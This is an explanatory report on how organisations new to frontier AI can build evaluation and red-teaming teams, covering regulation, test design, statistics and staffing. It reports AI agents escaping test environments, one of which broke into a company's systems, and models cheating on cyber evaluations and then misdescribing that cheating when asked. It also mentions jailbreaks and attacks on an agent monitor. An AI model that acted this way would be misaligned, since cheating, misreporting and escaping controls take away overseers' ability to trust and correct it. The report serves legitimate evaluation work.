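# Building evaluation and red-teaming capacity in organisations new to frontier models

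## What frontier-model evaluation is and who is starting to do it

Frontier-model evaluation is the structured testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Testers want to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how reliably its safeguards prevent harm. Until recently, most testers worked for the companies that build the models or for a few non-profits and government institutes. During 2026 lawmakers, and then the companies, called for more outside testing than those non-profits and institutes can supply. Ministries, audit firms, consultancies and ordinary businesses that have never tested a frontier model are now being asked to do so, or to judge other testers' work.

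### Terms

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose model or system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests. A model can therefore stop being frontier without changing, as better ones are released. Many regulations instead use a threshold of computing power or revenue, which is easier to administer, but Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it bears more directly on risk. A new organisation will have to keep learning after its first competent test, because next year's frontier models will be different.

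An evaluation is a structured test of a model, or of a system that combines a model with other software. Some evaluations measure capability, the most that a model can do. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the tester gives the model access to a deliberately vulnerable computer system and checks whether the model can break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, advises reviewers to check whether such exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles.

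Other evaluations examine a model's propensities, meaning the behaviours it tends to show without being asked for them. A tester might set a programming task that has no honest solution and record whether the model admits failure or fakes a passing result. Safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model hold. The tester requests forbidden instructions in many disguised forms, or breaks a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. According to Brundage and colleagues, specialist organisations such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs already test the robustness of individual systems, but few outsiders test the defences that span a company's whole platform.

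Red-teaming means trying to make a model, system or safeguard fail in order to find its weaknesses. It differs from running a fixed set of questions because the tester adapts to what the model does. The results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and the worst behaviour a team finds is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. An unskilled team will tend to find less, so its report will tend to look more reassuring, which is the main reason for caution about a rapid influx of beginners.

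An audit is broader than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit can include model evaluations, but an auditor can do much of the work from documents and interviews.

A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation separate from the model's developer. Most have had to work from outside, sending inputs to a model and studying its outputs. An embedded evaluator is a third party who works inside the company, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026. One person from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation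 and Threat Research) spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses to monitor its AI agents.

### The kinds of new organisation

Governments began evaluating frontier models early. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and they belong to an international network whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. A government institute needs evaluation skill to run its own tests, particularly those that draw on classified knowledge a developer does not have. Many governments seem to have set up an office for this work before acquiring the skill to do it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August,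 and judged most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The review misses whatever governments keep secret, and the report warns against reading it as a ranking.

Regulators have a different need, because they may never run a test but still have to decide whose tests to believe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of 2025 shows how this happens. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies gain the power to check the claims. A regulator of a single sector, such as banking or medicine, would also ask how a model behaves in that setting and with those users, which a general evaluation leaves open.

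Audit and consulting firms already know how to handle a client's confidential records, document evidence and defend a conclusion. Some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors. Methods specific to AI, such as testing the protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its resistance to hostile inputs, are much less mature, and a firm cannot simply carry them over from its existing practice. These firms also bring a familiar conflict of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) pointed out that Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded partner, already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies.

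Many graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors have the technical skills to evaluate frontier models but no experience of working under an auditor's rules. Brundage and colleagues see them as a large pool of talent that could help the field grow quickly, and propose extra training for them. They also acknowledge the problem of people moving back and forth between auditing AI companies and working for them.

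Companies that only use frontier models need evaluation skills to decide which model to buy, what to let it do, and when to withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues hope that shared audits will spare most of these companies the expense of testing, but audits can only partly do that. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings where the tests took place. A hospital or an insurer would therefore still have to try the model on its own tasks.

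Few newcomers will have everything they need in house. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports on guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, under which proper evaluation requires expertise ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. Brundage and colleagues expect teams that combine large firms with small specialist organisations, with some confusion over who is accountable for the result.

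### Commissioning tests and running them

An organisation that commissions tests needs less capacity than one that runs them. It has to state the claim it wants tested, judge whether the proposed test bears on that claim, and understand what conclusions the test conditions support. It does not need to build test environments or write the software that runs a model on a task.

NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its public release, received four, and narrowed the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, gives 20 business days as the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs. A competent commissioner can see that a clean result from four days deserves less weight than one from twenty, and can ask what the evaluator left out, without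 knowing how to write a biology test.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between re-running a developer's tests, reviewing their design, and reviewing the whole argument from results to a conclusion about safety. A design review can catch a test that is too easy to give warning, or one that measures general knowledge of microbiology when the danger lies in practical laboratory ability. It cannot catch software errors or faults that appear only during a run, so someone has to repeat the test to find those. A regulator or purchaser with no hands-on experience therefore depends on someone who has it, and may want a few staff who have run evaluations even if the organisation never intends to run its own.

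### The size of the existing field

The usual estimate of how many people already do this work comes from Brundage and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes likely employ only a few hundred full-time staff focused on frontier AI. They based this on public information about the main organisations. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, had about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. They give no number for the US centre, saying only that it operates with substantially fewer resources.

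The printed numbers add up to roughly 140 to 170. The paper's estimate of "a few hundred" also includes the American centre, the other national institutes and smaller evaluators such as SecureBio and Transluce, for which it gives no counts. Several of the paper's contributors work at the organisations it covers, so they were well placed to judge, but the estimate is only an informed order of magnitude. It also leaves out the developers' own testing teams. No newer count seems to have appeared, and the estimate may now be low because it predates the pledges of September 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund regular measurement of how much audit capacity exists and how fast it grows.

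A few hundred people may be enough, depending on how thorough the work has to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out significant deception by it. They think the field could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels by recruiting from neighbouring professions, but could not immediately meet a general demand for the highest level.

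### Where the demand comes from

Much of the new demand followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. The best known occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues also record general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

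On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord. Among other things, it commits the companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Under that wording, they could choose an auditing firm that has never tested a model.

Statutes are more durable than pledges, but they do not necessarily require anyone to test a model. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit each year, with the first audits due in 2028. According to the text quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the audit covers compliance with the relevant section of the law, which includes a duty to publish a safety framework. An auditor might be able to check much of that through records and interviews. This helps explain why NPR could still report in the autumn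 that no law required third-party evaluations.

In Europe, developers that sign the voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models if they can find any, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the obligation. Demand may spread further, as nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry.

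California has gone furthest towards making AI auditing a profession. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom signed two laws in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models and systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. An executive order later that month sped up both. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027. The agency will have to define competence in a field where Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation scheme in January.

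The same order asked for expert advice on stronger measures. The resulting report appeared on 16 November, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented it two days later. Its four outside advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the summary in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

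CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation without sufficient independence or technical expertise. The experts also want California to consider assigning evaluators to companies, so that developers no longer choose their own. An inexperienced firm could then get work without a developer having to choose it, but the state would be responsible if it assigned a team that was not ready. These proposals are not binding. The legislature would have to pass them, and it returns on 7 December.

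Evaluations may also be worse when the law compels them. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, recognises the danger of tests staged to reassure the public, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. The two views are compatible if the law specifies how thorough an evaluation must be as well as requiring one, but a regulator can enforce such a rule only if it can recognise a shallow evaluation.

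In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessment. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add audits of the use of AI to build new AI models, and would override only those state laws that are less strict. Trahan's office said the original plan was to federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The final wording will therefore help determine whether a new audit firm prepares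 for one national standard or several state ones.

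## What an evaluation team must be able to do

An evaluation starts with a decision someone has to make and ends with a report that person can use. The team chooses tasks, tries to get the model's best performance, runs the tests, reads what the model did and works out how strong a conclusion the scores can support. Suppose a national cybersecurity agency that has never tested a frontier model must decide whether to make hospitals fix known software flaws sooner, because a new model might help criminals break into hospital networks.

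The agency would find public guidance for much of the work. In July 2026 the international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), completed its first best-practice document, with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as coordinator. The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that software grades automatically, often with the help of another language model, because the network expects new third-party evaluators to begin with these. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the practices as preliminary and suggests that such tests may particularly suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources.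 Comments on the draft closed in March, and no final version seems to have appeared.

NIST's draft covers analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES doesn't cover interpreting results, red-teaming or building new tests. It also gives only partial help with agents (models that use tools over many steps), which are needed for hacking tasks. Nobody seems to have counted how often new teams make particular errors, so the best guide to beginners' mistakes is what experienced evaluators warn against.

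### The decision and the threat

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice from the French institute INESIA (the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security) for teams with limited time, computing power, access and expertise. INESIA recommends first establishing what decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. For example, the agency might decide in advance to shorten the hospitals' deadline if the model solves more than a quarter of a set of realistic tasks. If it would keep the deadline whatever the score, it doesn't need to run the test.

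For this step, the team must be able to question the official who will use the result, a skill many auditors and policy advisers already have. A technically minded new team may be tempted to run a well-known test first and look for a use for the score afterwards. NAAIMES describes a safeguard called preregistration, in which the team writes and approves its experiments and a draft report before it starts working on the model.

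Next the team has to describe how the harm would come about, which AISI calls risk modelling in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the test prompts should reflect that person's limited knowledge, and could come from recordings of such users. AISI also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area gives little reassurance about another. A team that specifies only "cyber risk" in its plan will probably measure whatever its tasks happen to cover.

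Companies testing a product built on a model usually worry more about failures than attacks. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* suggests they ask what the system can do, how each feature might fail, which safeguards are in place, and what happens if those fail too. Whether a team is testing for failures or attacks, it needs someone who knows the setting. A machine-learning engineer is unlikely to know which hospital systems criminals attack, or which ones staff could do without for a day.

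### Choosing tasks

Most new teams will use benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. NAAIMES advises them to survey public benchmarks, read individual items, and write down what each benchmark measures and how that relates to their purpose. They should also check whether models may have seen the questions in training, and whether the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them.

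Much of this can be done by following a checklist, but judging a test's quality is harder. *Lessons from Developing and Maintaining Open-Source AI Evaluations* (2025), which reports the experience of people who maintain a public collection of tests, lists incomplete documentation among their difficulties and says that assessing a test's credibility and usefulness often takes expertise in its subject. Teams can easily go wrong by trusting a benchmark's name. NIST has observed that claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the underlying benchmark measures.

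The chemistry benchmark DualChem shows how much work a good set of questions can take. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it with NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts curated its 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale reports that the best models got about 67% right, so the benchmark can still measure improvement. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check them for errors.

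The team also needs a baseline to compare a model's score with. AISI compares models with other leading models or with people, who may be experts or non-experts depending on the threat. When the baseline is people, evaluators must decide how much time participants get, whether they can use the internet, and how to make sure they try. The agency could ask junior security testers to attempt its tasks. A model that solves 30% of the tasks would fall well short of the testers if they solved 80% in an afternoon, but would outperform them if they solved 5%.

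Even a well-chosen task set does not directly measure how much a criminal would gain from a model, so evaluators also run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and need careful design, and official guidance on them is only now appearing, so a first team could sensibly leave them to others. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, was opened for comment as a first draft on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February.

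### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the instructions were unclear, the software gave it no way to open a file, or a safeguard made it refuse. AISI's methods include rewriting prompts, changing settings, training the model further on similar tasks, getting past its safeguards, and scaffolding, which means building software around the model that gives it tools and lets it try again. Even so, AISI said in an early account that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a determined attacker would achieve.

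A beginner who uses the default settings will therefore tend to report a score that is too low. But not every test calls for maximum effort. If the agency wanted to know how well a model would help hospital staff, it should use the kind of prompts those staff would write. NAAIMES advises scoring all the models in a comparison the same way, but allows different prompts for each model when the aim is to find that model's best performance.

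A team's score will be too high if it adjusts its prompts on the same tasks it uses for the final score, because the prompts will come to fit those tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

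The rule is easy to learn, but following it requires a large collection of tasks. To finish with 50 unseen tasks, the agency would need roughly 170 to 250 in all. If it had only 50 in all, it would have 10 to 15 left for the score it reports, which is too few to draw much of a conclusion from. NAAIMES adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more, so a team with a large collection can keep a larger share for the final score.

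Knowing when to stop is harder. A team that has improved a score from 10% to 30% cannot tell from the number alone whether another week would bring it to 50%. Computing budgets also matter. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because low-budget tests can underestimate what models can do.

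That warning complicates INESIA's advice to start with lightweight tests and go deeper if they show a signal. AISI's early plan was similar. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results led to one or two weeks of manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks with experts. AISI acknowledged that it did not know how often the first stage would miss something. A small team can still start with lightweight tests if it gives more weight to a test that finds a dangerous ability than to one that finds nothing, since finding nothing may only mean that the team did not try hard enough.

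### Running the test and reading transcripts

Before the full run, the team should try a few tasks to check that everything works. NAAIMES recommends comparing these first results with published scores for the same model, because the hosting service may run a degraded version. The team should record the model version, the host, the settings and the version of its own code. Standard evaluation software records some of this automatically. A new team can easily waste its budget by launching everything at once, or keep only the average score and later be unable to explain it.

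Only the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did, show how it reached a score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, gives a clear reason to read them. It reported that every model AISI had checked in its cyber capability evaluations sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal by a route the task should not allow, either by going outside the task's scope or by breaking its rules. The term does not necessarily imply intent to deceive. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counted five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and put the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, at 14.1%.

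AISI believes that none of these attempts succeeded undetected in the results it has published. It used another language model to search the transcripts, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model can miss cases. It also reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. Two easier checks were unreliable. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, their answers did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often did not mention cheating either.

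Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST's centre in November 2025, searched for cheating in old transcripts from three sets of coding and hacking tests. On two of them, models succeeded by cheating in a fraction of 1% of the logs. On the third, one of the centre's own cyber tests, the figure was 4.8%. They too regarded these as minimum figures. Cheating can therefore be negligible on one test but common enough on another to change a close decision, and a team cannot tell which is true of its own test without checking the transcripts.

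Suppose the agency's model solves 15 of 50 tasks. If two of the solutions turn out to be cheating, the score falls from 30% to 26%. Failed runs can also lead the team to underestimate the model. If five of the 35 failures were refusals, or answers in a format the grader did not recognise, the model might have been able to solve as many as 18 tasks without cheating. The team should retry those five with better instructions before it reports a limit on the model's ability.

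Anyone reading transcripts needs to know what an honest solution looks like and notice when a model takes an odd route to it. When there are thousands of transcripts, software can pick out suspicious passages, but NAAIMES advises checking the software's judgements against human ones on a representative sample. The team can also find its own mistakes by reading transcripts. AISI once accidentally gave a model a task that was impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

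### Scoring

The agency's hacking tasks are easy to score, because the model either retrieves the hidden text or does not. Written answers are harder to score, because two correct answers may share hardly any words and a fluent wrong answer can look better than a clumsy correct one. Evaluators often have another language model grade the answers using a rubric, which lists what a response must contain to earn each mark. Someone who knows the subject has to write the rubric. AISI had domain experts write its rubrics and calibrated the automatic grader against scores from human experts.

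A new team may skip that comparison because the grader's marks look plausible. To find out whether the grader is too generous, the team only needs people to mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's marks. NAAIMES also warns that automation can draw evaluators towards whatever is easy to score. For example, finding the hidden text proves that the model got into a system, but a hospital would also want to know whether its staff would have noticed.

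### Two calculations

A model that succeeds on 15 of 50 tasks, attempting each once, scores 30%. The standard error estimates how far such a score typically is from the true rate because of chance. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 17% to 43%.

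The agency's threshold of 25% lies well inside that interval, so the test does not show whether the true rate is above the threshold. A beginner who runs the test properly but reports only "30%, above the threshold" would still mislead the minister. Quadrupling the number of tasks to 200 would halve the error, but the interval would still run from about 24% to 36%. To separate 30% from 25%, the agency would need more than 320 tasks. NAAIMES recommends doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before choosing the number of tasks.

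Repeating the same 50 tasks does not solve the problem. If the model always solves 15 of them and never solves the other 35, every repetition will give exactly 30%, but a different 50 tasks might give 20% or 40%. NIST addresses such questions in another document, AI 800-3, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to Executive Gov, NIST treats accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on similar questions in general as separate measures that need separate calculations. The agency testing the model needs the second measure because it cares about hospitals, but calculating it assumes that the agency's tasks are a fair sample of what an attacker would face.

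The second calculation concerns repeated attempts. If a model solves a task in 10% of single attempts, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. If all the agency's tasks were like this, the model would score around 10% with one attempt per task and around 65% with ten. The threshold is far from both scores and lies between them, so whether the model reaches it depends on the number of attempts, which the agency never specified.

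The right success rate to report depends on the threat. A criminal who can try ten times without anyone noticing, and can tell when an attempt has worked, needs only one success. A hospital that lets a model update patient records needs it to work every time, and a model that succeeds in 90% of single attempts will succeed ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. An average over many tasks can also mislead. If a 10% average comes from five tasks that the model always solves and 45 that it never solves, giving it ten attempts at each task will still solve only 10% of them.

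Extra attempts cost money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, a little under $2 each. At that price the agency could give each of its 50 tasks ten attempts for less than $1,000. But the same article reports that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agents were set up, so the agency should time and price a few runs before it promises anything.

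### The report

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) sets out what members of the international network agreed about reporting. Evaluators should describe each evaluation separately (including the elicitation), explain their uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also check quality, for example by analysing transcripts, even when resources are limited. The network did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

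An evaluation team must be able to report results to a minister without overstating them. The agency could not have enough evidence to say "The model cannot break into hospital networks." It could defend saying that, after three weeks of elicitation, the model solved 15 of 50 tasks in one attempt each, two of those 15 by cheating, and that the result does not show whether the true rate is above or below a quarter. The minister may find that unsatisfying, but she can then pay for more tasks or decide on the deadline for other reasons.

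Evaluators also have to decide what not to publish. The Canadian institute favours openness about an evaluation's aims and methods, but would withhold sensitive material such as dangerous test questions and details of how testers got past safeguards. A newcomer could publish something an attacker can use, or withhold so much that nobody can judge the work.

### How red-teaming differs

If the minister had asked whether criminals could get past the model's safeguards, the agency would have needed a fixed set of tasks less than it needed red-teamers, who adapt their attacks as they go. AISI described two ways for experts to search for weaknesses. In scenario-based probing, the expert checks whether a model will help with the known steps of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert starts from an aim, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far the model can get.

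Both methods depend on people who know the subject, because a dangerous answer and a harmless one may look alike to anyone else. A chemist can see whether a model's instructions include the difficult step. The work is also slow. AISI noted that red-teaming usually covers fewer areas than automated testing and usually tries each scenario only once, so a different expert might have found something else. Competitions are one way to involve more people. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes contests to develop new attacks as a distinctive way to assess how secure AI systems are.

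Red-teaming cannot prove that a flaw is absent, however many people take part. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the success rate of attempts of that kind could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The simple formula for the standard error gives zero in this case, so a beginner may wrongly report certainty. The 50 failures also give no evidence about an attack that nobody thought of. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, ways of getting past safeguards that work for many different requests, against the best-defended systems. A team that had found nothing in January with manually written attacks would have had to test again.

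A red-team report is most useful when it describes who took part, what they knew, what access they had, how long they spent and which approaches they tried.

### Which skills can a team learn from documents?

No experiment seems to have compared evaluators who only read the guidance with evaluators who also worked beside experienced colleagues, so the last column of the table is a judgement. The entry is "documents" where written guidance gives a rule that a beginner can follow and a colleague can check, and "practice" where the guidance names the task but leaves the decisive judgement to the evaluator.

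| Skill | Typical beginner's mistake | Learned mainly from |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the decision and the threshold | Running a test before knowing what it is for | Documents |
| Describing the threat or failure | Testing "cyber risk" in general | Practice, with knowledge of the setting |
| Checking a benchmark's size, difficulty and exposure | Using a saturated test or one that models have seen | Documents |
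| Judging whether tasks represent the real danger | Trusting the benchmark's name | Practice, with subject knowledge |
| Separating tuning tasks from final tasks | Tuning on the tasks used for the reported score | Documents |
| Eliciting full ability and knowing when to stop | Taking a poor set-up for a limit of the model | Practice |
| Recording settings and keeping logs | Saving only the average score | Documents |
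| Finding faults in a run | Accepting a score from a broken task or a degraded model | Practice |
| Reading transcripts | Counting cheating as success, or refusal as inability | Practice |
| Writing a rubric | Rewarding answers that merely sound right | Practice, with subject knowledge |
| Checking an automatic grader | Skipping the comparison with human marks | Documents |
| Calculating sampling error and the effect of repeated attempts | Reporting one number without an interval or the number of attempts | Documents |
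| Writing conclusions | Turning "we did not find it" into "it cannot" | Both |
| Red-teaming | Treating a clean result as proof of safety | Practice, with subject knowledge |

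## Staffing and training a first team

A manager can give new staff a rule for keeping tuning tasks separate from final tasks, but deciding when elicitation has gone far enough takes judgement that no rule can replace. A new organisation has to hire people who already have that judgement or give its own staff time to develop it. The UK's AISI probably has the fullest public record of a government trying to do this from almost nothing. AISI wrote most of that record, which covers whom the institute hired in more detail than how well they learned to test.

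### The roles

The research lead decides what to test, how much evidence is enough and what the team may conclude. An organisation with no evaluators will find this post the hardest to fill, because its interviewers may be unable to tell whether a confident candidate is also skilled. For technical jobs, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page describes a short written statement, one or two skills assessments such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews. A new organisation can copy those steps but may have to ask an experienced partner to mark the coding test.

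Evaluation engineers write the software that runs a model on the tasks, give the model its tools and find out why runs fail. Domain experts help write the tasks and rubrics and judge the model's answers. Many will never have programmed, so engineers have to work directly with them to turn a nurse's or chemist's knowledge into a test.

Security staff keep the test inside its boundaries and protect dangerous transcripts, passwords and unreleased models. Even on a team that studies hacking, someone other than the hacking expert should watch whether the model escapes the test environment, because the expert will be busy trying to get it to break into systems.

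The programme manager agrees dates with the developer, obtains approvals and makes sure the report arrives before the decision it is meant to inform. The AI Security Institute considers the job specialised enough to advertise it for a single area of work, as in its August 2026 post for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. A lawyer settles in advance what the team may publish, whether the developer can object, and who pays if a test damages another organisation's computers. Most first teams need a lawyer only part-time.

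For the cybersecurity agency that has to decide on the hospitals' deadline, a minimum team might consist of a research lead, two evaluation engineers, a specialist in hospital networks, a security engineer and a programme manager, with a lawyer on call from elsewhere in the agency. This is an illustration, since no study seems to have established how small a competent team can be. The second evaluation engineer checks the first one's code and reads transcripts independently. Only one person fills each of the other roles, so one resignation could stop the work. The same six people could not also cover biological weapons, which would require at least a different expert and different tasks.

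AISI's pay scale gives a rough idea of the cost. Its advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* lists five levels, from £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Suppose the agency pays its research lead £145,000, the two engineers and the hospital specialist £110,000 each, and the other two £90,000 each. With pension contributions at AISI's rate of 28.97% of base salary, the team would cost about £750,000 a year. Payroll taxes, computing and legal advice would be extra.

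Those other costs can exceed the salaries. If 100 people at the AI Security Institute (AISI) earned the top advertised salary, their pay and pensions would come to about £16.5 million, a quarter of its £66 million annual budget. The rest has to cover policy and operations staff and everything AISI buys from outside. According to its *About* page, AISI also has priority access to the government's supercomputers. A consultancy or hospital group would have to rent machines instead.

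### Four ways to staff the team

An organisation can employ a permanent core team, borrow people on secondment (a fixed-term loan from their usual employer), supplement a small core team with contracted experts, or outsource the testing and keep only enough expertise in-house to commission and judge it. Nobody appears to have used data to compare these options, so the entries in the table are judgements, based partly on what happened at AISI.

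| Staffing model | Speed | Cost | Retention | What stays when people leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent core | Slow, because of recruitment and vetting | Salaries every year, even between tests | Depends on pay, promotion and workload | Code, records and the judgement of remaining colleagues |
| Secondment | Quick once the home employer agrees | Often shared with the home employer | Ends on a date known in advance | Little, unless permanent staff worked beside the secondee |
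| Contracted experts around a small core | Quick for rare specialists | High daily rates, but only when needed | Experts may be busy with other clients | Code and methods, but less of the subject knowledge |
| Full outsourcing with an informed buyer | Quickest, if a supplier is free | A fee for each test and one or two salaries | The supplier deals with its own turnover; losing the buyer is serious | Reports and experience of buying, but no ability to test |

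AISI used the first three together. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), announced in its first progress report that the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, would join on secondment to help develop tests of social effects. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. The Taskforce worked with Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, on the overlap between hacking and AI. Heidy Khlaaf, who led that work, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI.

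These arrangements gave a team only a few weeks old access to people it could hardly have recruited outright. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, mention similar arrangements at other institutes, including joint university appointments, research sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships. All of them let a government use a researcher's skill without matching an AI company's salary for years. But the researcher's main career is elsewhere, so the host has to decide early who will take over the work.

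Secondments from AI companies can also create conflicts of interest, because a secondee may have to test a product of the company they will return to. The Taskforce applied its department's normal conflict-of-interest policy to all appointments. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of New York Times reporting from May 2026. A small agency might instead bar secondees from testing their own employer's models. If only four or five developers are important, though, that rule could exclude its best evaluator from a large share of the work.

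An organisation can outsource all of this work only if suppliers have time, and the specialist evaluation firms are small. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year, CNBC (2026) reported in October. Larger firms are entering the market, including Accenture through its AI business Faculty, but a buyer will have to check whether the people it is offered have tested a frontier model before. It can ask to see a past report and to meet the people who would read the transcripts.

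A small core team supported by contracted experts looks like the best start for most organisations that expect to test more than once. Engineers are useful in every evaluation, but the team needs a specialist in, say, hospital networks mainly while it writes tasks and interprets results. The contract should give the core team ownership of the code and logs and the right to reuse the tasks. An organisation that needs only one evaluation every two years would do better with someone who knows enough to buy evaluations from others, because a permanent team would be out of practice most of the time.

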